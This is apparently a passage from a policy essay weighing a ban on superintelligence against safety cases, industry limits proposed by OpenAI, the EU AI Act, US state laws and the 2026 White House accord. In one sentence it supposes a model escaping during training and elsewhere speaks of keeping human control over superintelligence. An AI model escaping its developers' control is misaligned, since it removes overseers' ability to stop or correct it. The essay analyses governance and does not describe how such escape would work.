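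By November OpenAI had gone further, saying in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI's own staff make these decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group may review them, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. A British nuclear operator, by contrast, must satisfy an independent regulator, which assesses the safety case and can refuse permission to run the reactor.

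A safety case for training is also narrower than a case for building the model at all. It might show that a model can't escape during training without covering what the finished model would do to jobs or whether the public wants it. In the ICRP's terms, OpenAI is optimising protection for an activity that it assumes to be justified. But a strict enough rule could have the same effect as a ban. If developers had to show beyond reasonable doubt that people would keep control of a superintelligence, and none could, training one would be illegal. The safety case would then serve the same purpose as the Statement's first condition, but not its second.

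On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each limit. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the two wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. The proposal therefore allows, in principle, for permanent abstention. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that they did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

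In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. It could give the industry a common standard for safety cases, but it would be a weak judge of whether developers should stop building, because they would create it and could leave it.

### The case against abstaining

Amodei draws on personal experience to argue that not building AI would mean losing its benefits. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Promoters of a ban on superintelligence reply that they would keep most of these benefits. Their introduction to the Statement says that innovative AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", and the MIRI draft preserves existing applications. This reply is good if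 specialised systems can find the cures, but weaker for someone who, like Bostrom, expects the greatest benefit to be an end to ageing that only superintelligence could deliver.

Amodei would also accept a delay of a year or two because he thinks it would greatly reduce the risk of disaster. About 62 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent only a tenth of those deaths, a two-year delay would result in about 12 million deaths that AI could have prevented. His disagreement with supporters of a conditional ban is therefore partly about how long the world should wait and how much safer each further year would make it.

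The argument from rival states is that only careful countries would stop, leaving ruthless ones to build. Amodei fears that authoritarian governments would build powerful AI first, and President Trump rejected a slowdown in September because, he argued, whoever wins AI wins. But the MIRI draft would bind China, as would any prohibition that met the wishes of the Statement's signatories. The argument therefore counts against one country stopping alone, but it counts against a worldwide ban only if China would refuse to join or would cheat undetected. For this reason, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to answer the writer Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. Carlsmith has said that he supports a well-designed global restraint. If Amodei doesn't, his objection rests on AI's benefits or on his confidence that developers can build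 it safely, rather than on rival states.

Chinese participation would still be difficult to secure. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September plan an attempt to hold back China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese government has reason to suspect a proposal for a joint slowdown when it comes from someone who also wants to cut off its supply of chips. Supporters of a treaty can answer that, unlike Amodei, they would offer China joint leadership of the coalition.

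Another objection is that whoever enforces a ban would become too powerful. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who would hold the kill switch. Freedom Bunker reports that Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. Hot Air alleges that the outside evaluators Amodei favours have close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. A treaty that outlawed research would make the problem worse, since inspectors would have to monitor what scientists wrote and perhaps what they said to each other.

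Aguirre replies that building powerful AI would also concentrate power, perhaps more than any state now has, in a few companies that don't answer to the public. An agency that counts chips needs far less power than the owner of a superintelligence would have. I find this convincing for a cap on computation, which inspectors could enforce at a few large sites, but less convincing for a ban on ideas. Supporters would have a stronger case if the enforcing agency had a fixed term that legislatures had to renew.

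The last objection is that nobody can define the forbidden system. Superintelligence describes what a system can do, so developers can test for it only after they have built it. The word has also become less useful, because on 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that officials had 60 days to propose a definition. If that definition covered ordinary chatbots, an American ban on "super intelligence" would forbid them too.

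Supporters of a ban answer that law often forbids something measurable in place of the real danger, as speed limits do with reckless driving. A cap on computation will sometimes block a harmless model and miss a dangerous one, but officials can lower it as algorithms improve. OpenAI has the same problem with its own limits, which it wants to base partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, and InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. Any limit, including those that developers propose, is hard to define and therefore likely to produce errors, and supporters of a ban must argue that it would be worth them.

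### Whether any authority can refuse development

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans selling, putting into service or using certain AI systems, such as those that score people by their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, but it does not ban building them. The Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. If training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

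The Commission can demand further measures, restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. It cannot refuse permission to train, because developers don't need permission, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. The threat of losing some 450 million potential customers might still deter a company from training a model it could never sell in Europe, but it would do little to deter a company or government that wanted the model for its own use.

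New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish how they manage the most severe risks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Even the stricter bill that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but not from training it. Illinois's SB 315 likewise places duties on companies that have already decided to build.

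The lawmakers who led the drafting of three state laws on frontier AI don't claim that those laws are enough. In a September statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they urge the companies to work together and call coordinated pacing "likely the only" kind of mechanism capable of preventing a catastrophe. They probably would not have made this appeal if their laws let an official halt a dangerous training run.

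Existing law may even make it harder for companies to agree not to build frontier AI. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Two companies might therefore need legal advice before agreeing to stop training, although neither would need permission to start the largest training run to date.

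Trump and six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises internal controls during training and deployment, a team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to make sure problems get fixed. Business Standard notes that there is no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The signatories wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" (The Tribune, *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*). Such a law would still require companies to find and fix faults, but none of the four measures gives an outsider the power to stop a training run whose faults nobody can fix.

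American officials have more influence over releases. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme, which Trump ordered in June, for the government to examine frontier models before their public release. The developer has built the model by then and can decline to take part. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February 2027. Congress could then create a power to refuse permission for training if it adopted something like Amodei's principles.

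An agreement between Washington and Beijing would matter more than any of these measures, because it could lead both countries to abstain together instead of one abstaining alone. After Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and continuing talks on AI, with the next round due by November. Amodei welcomed these steps. Regular talks could build the trust that a treaty would need, but neither government promised in September to limit what its developers train.
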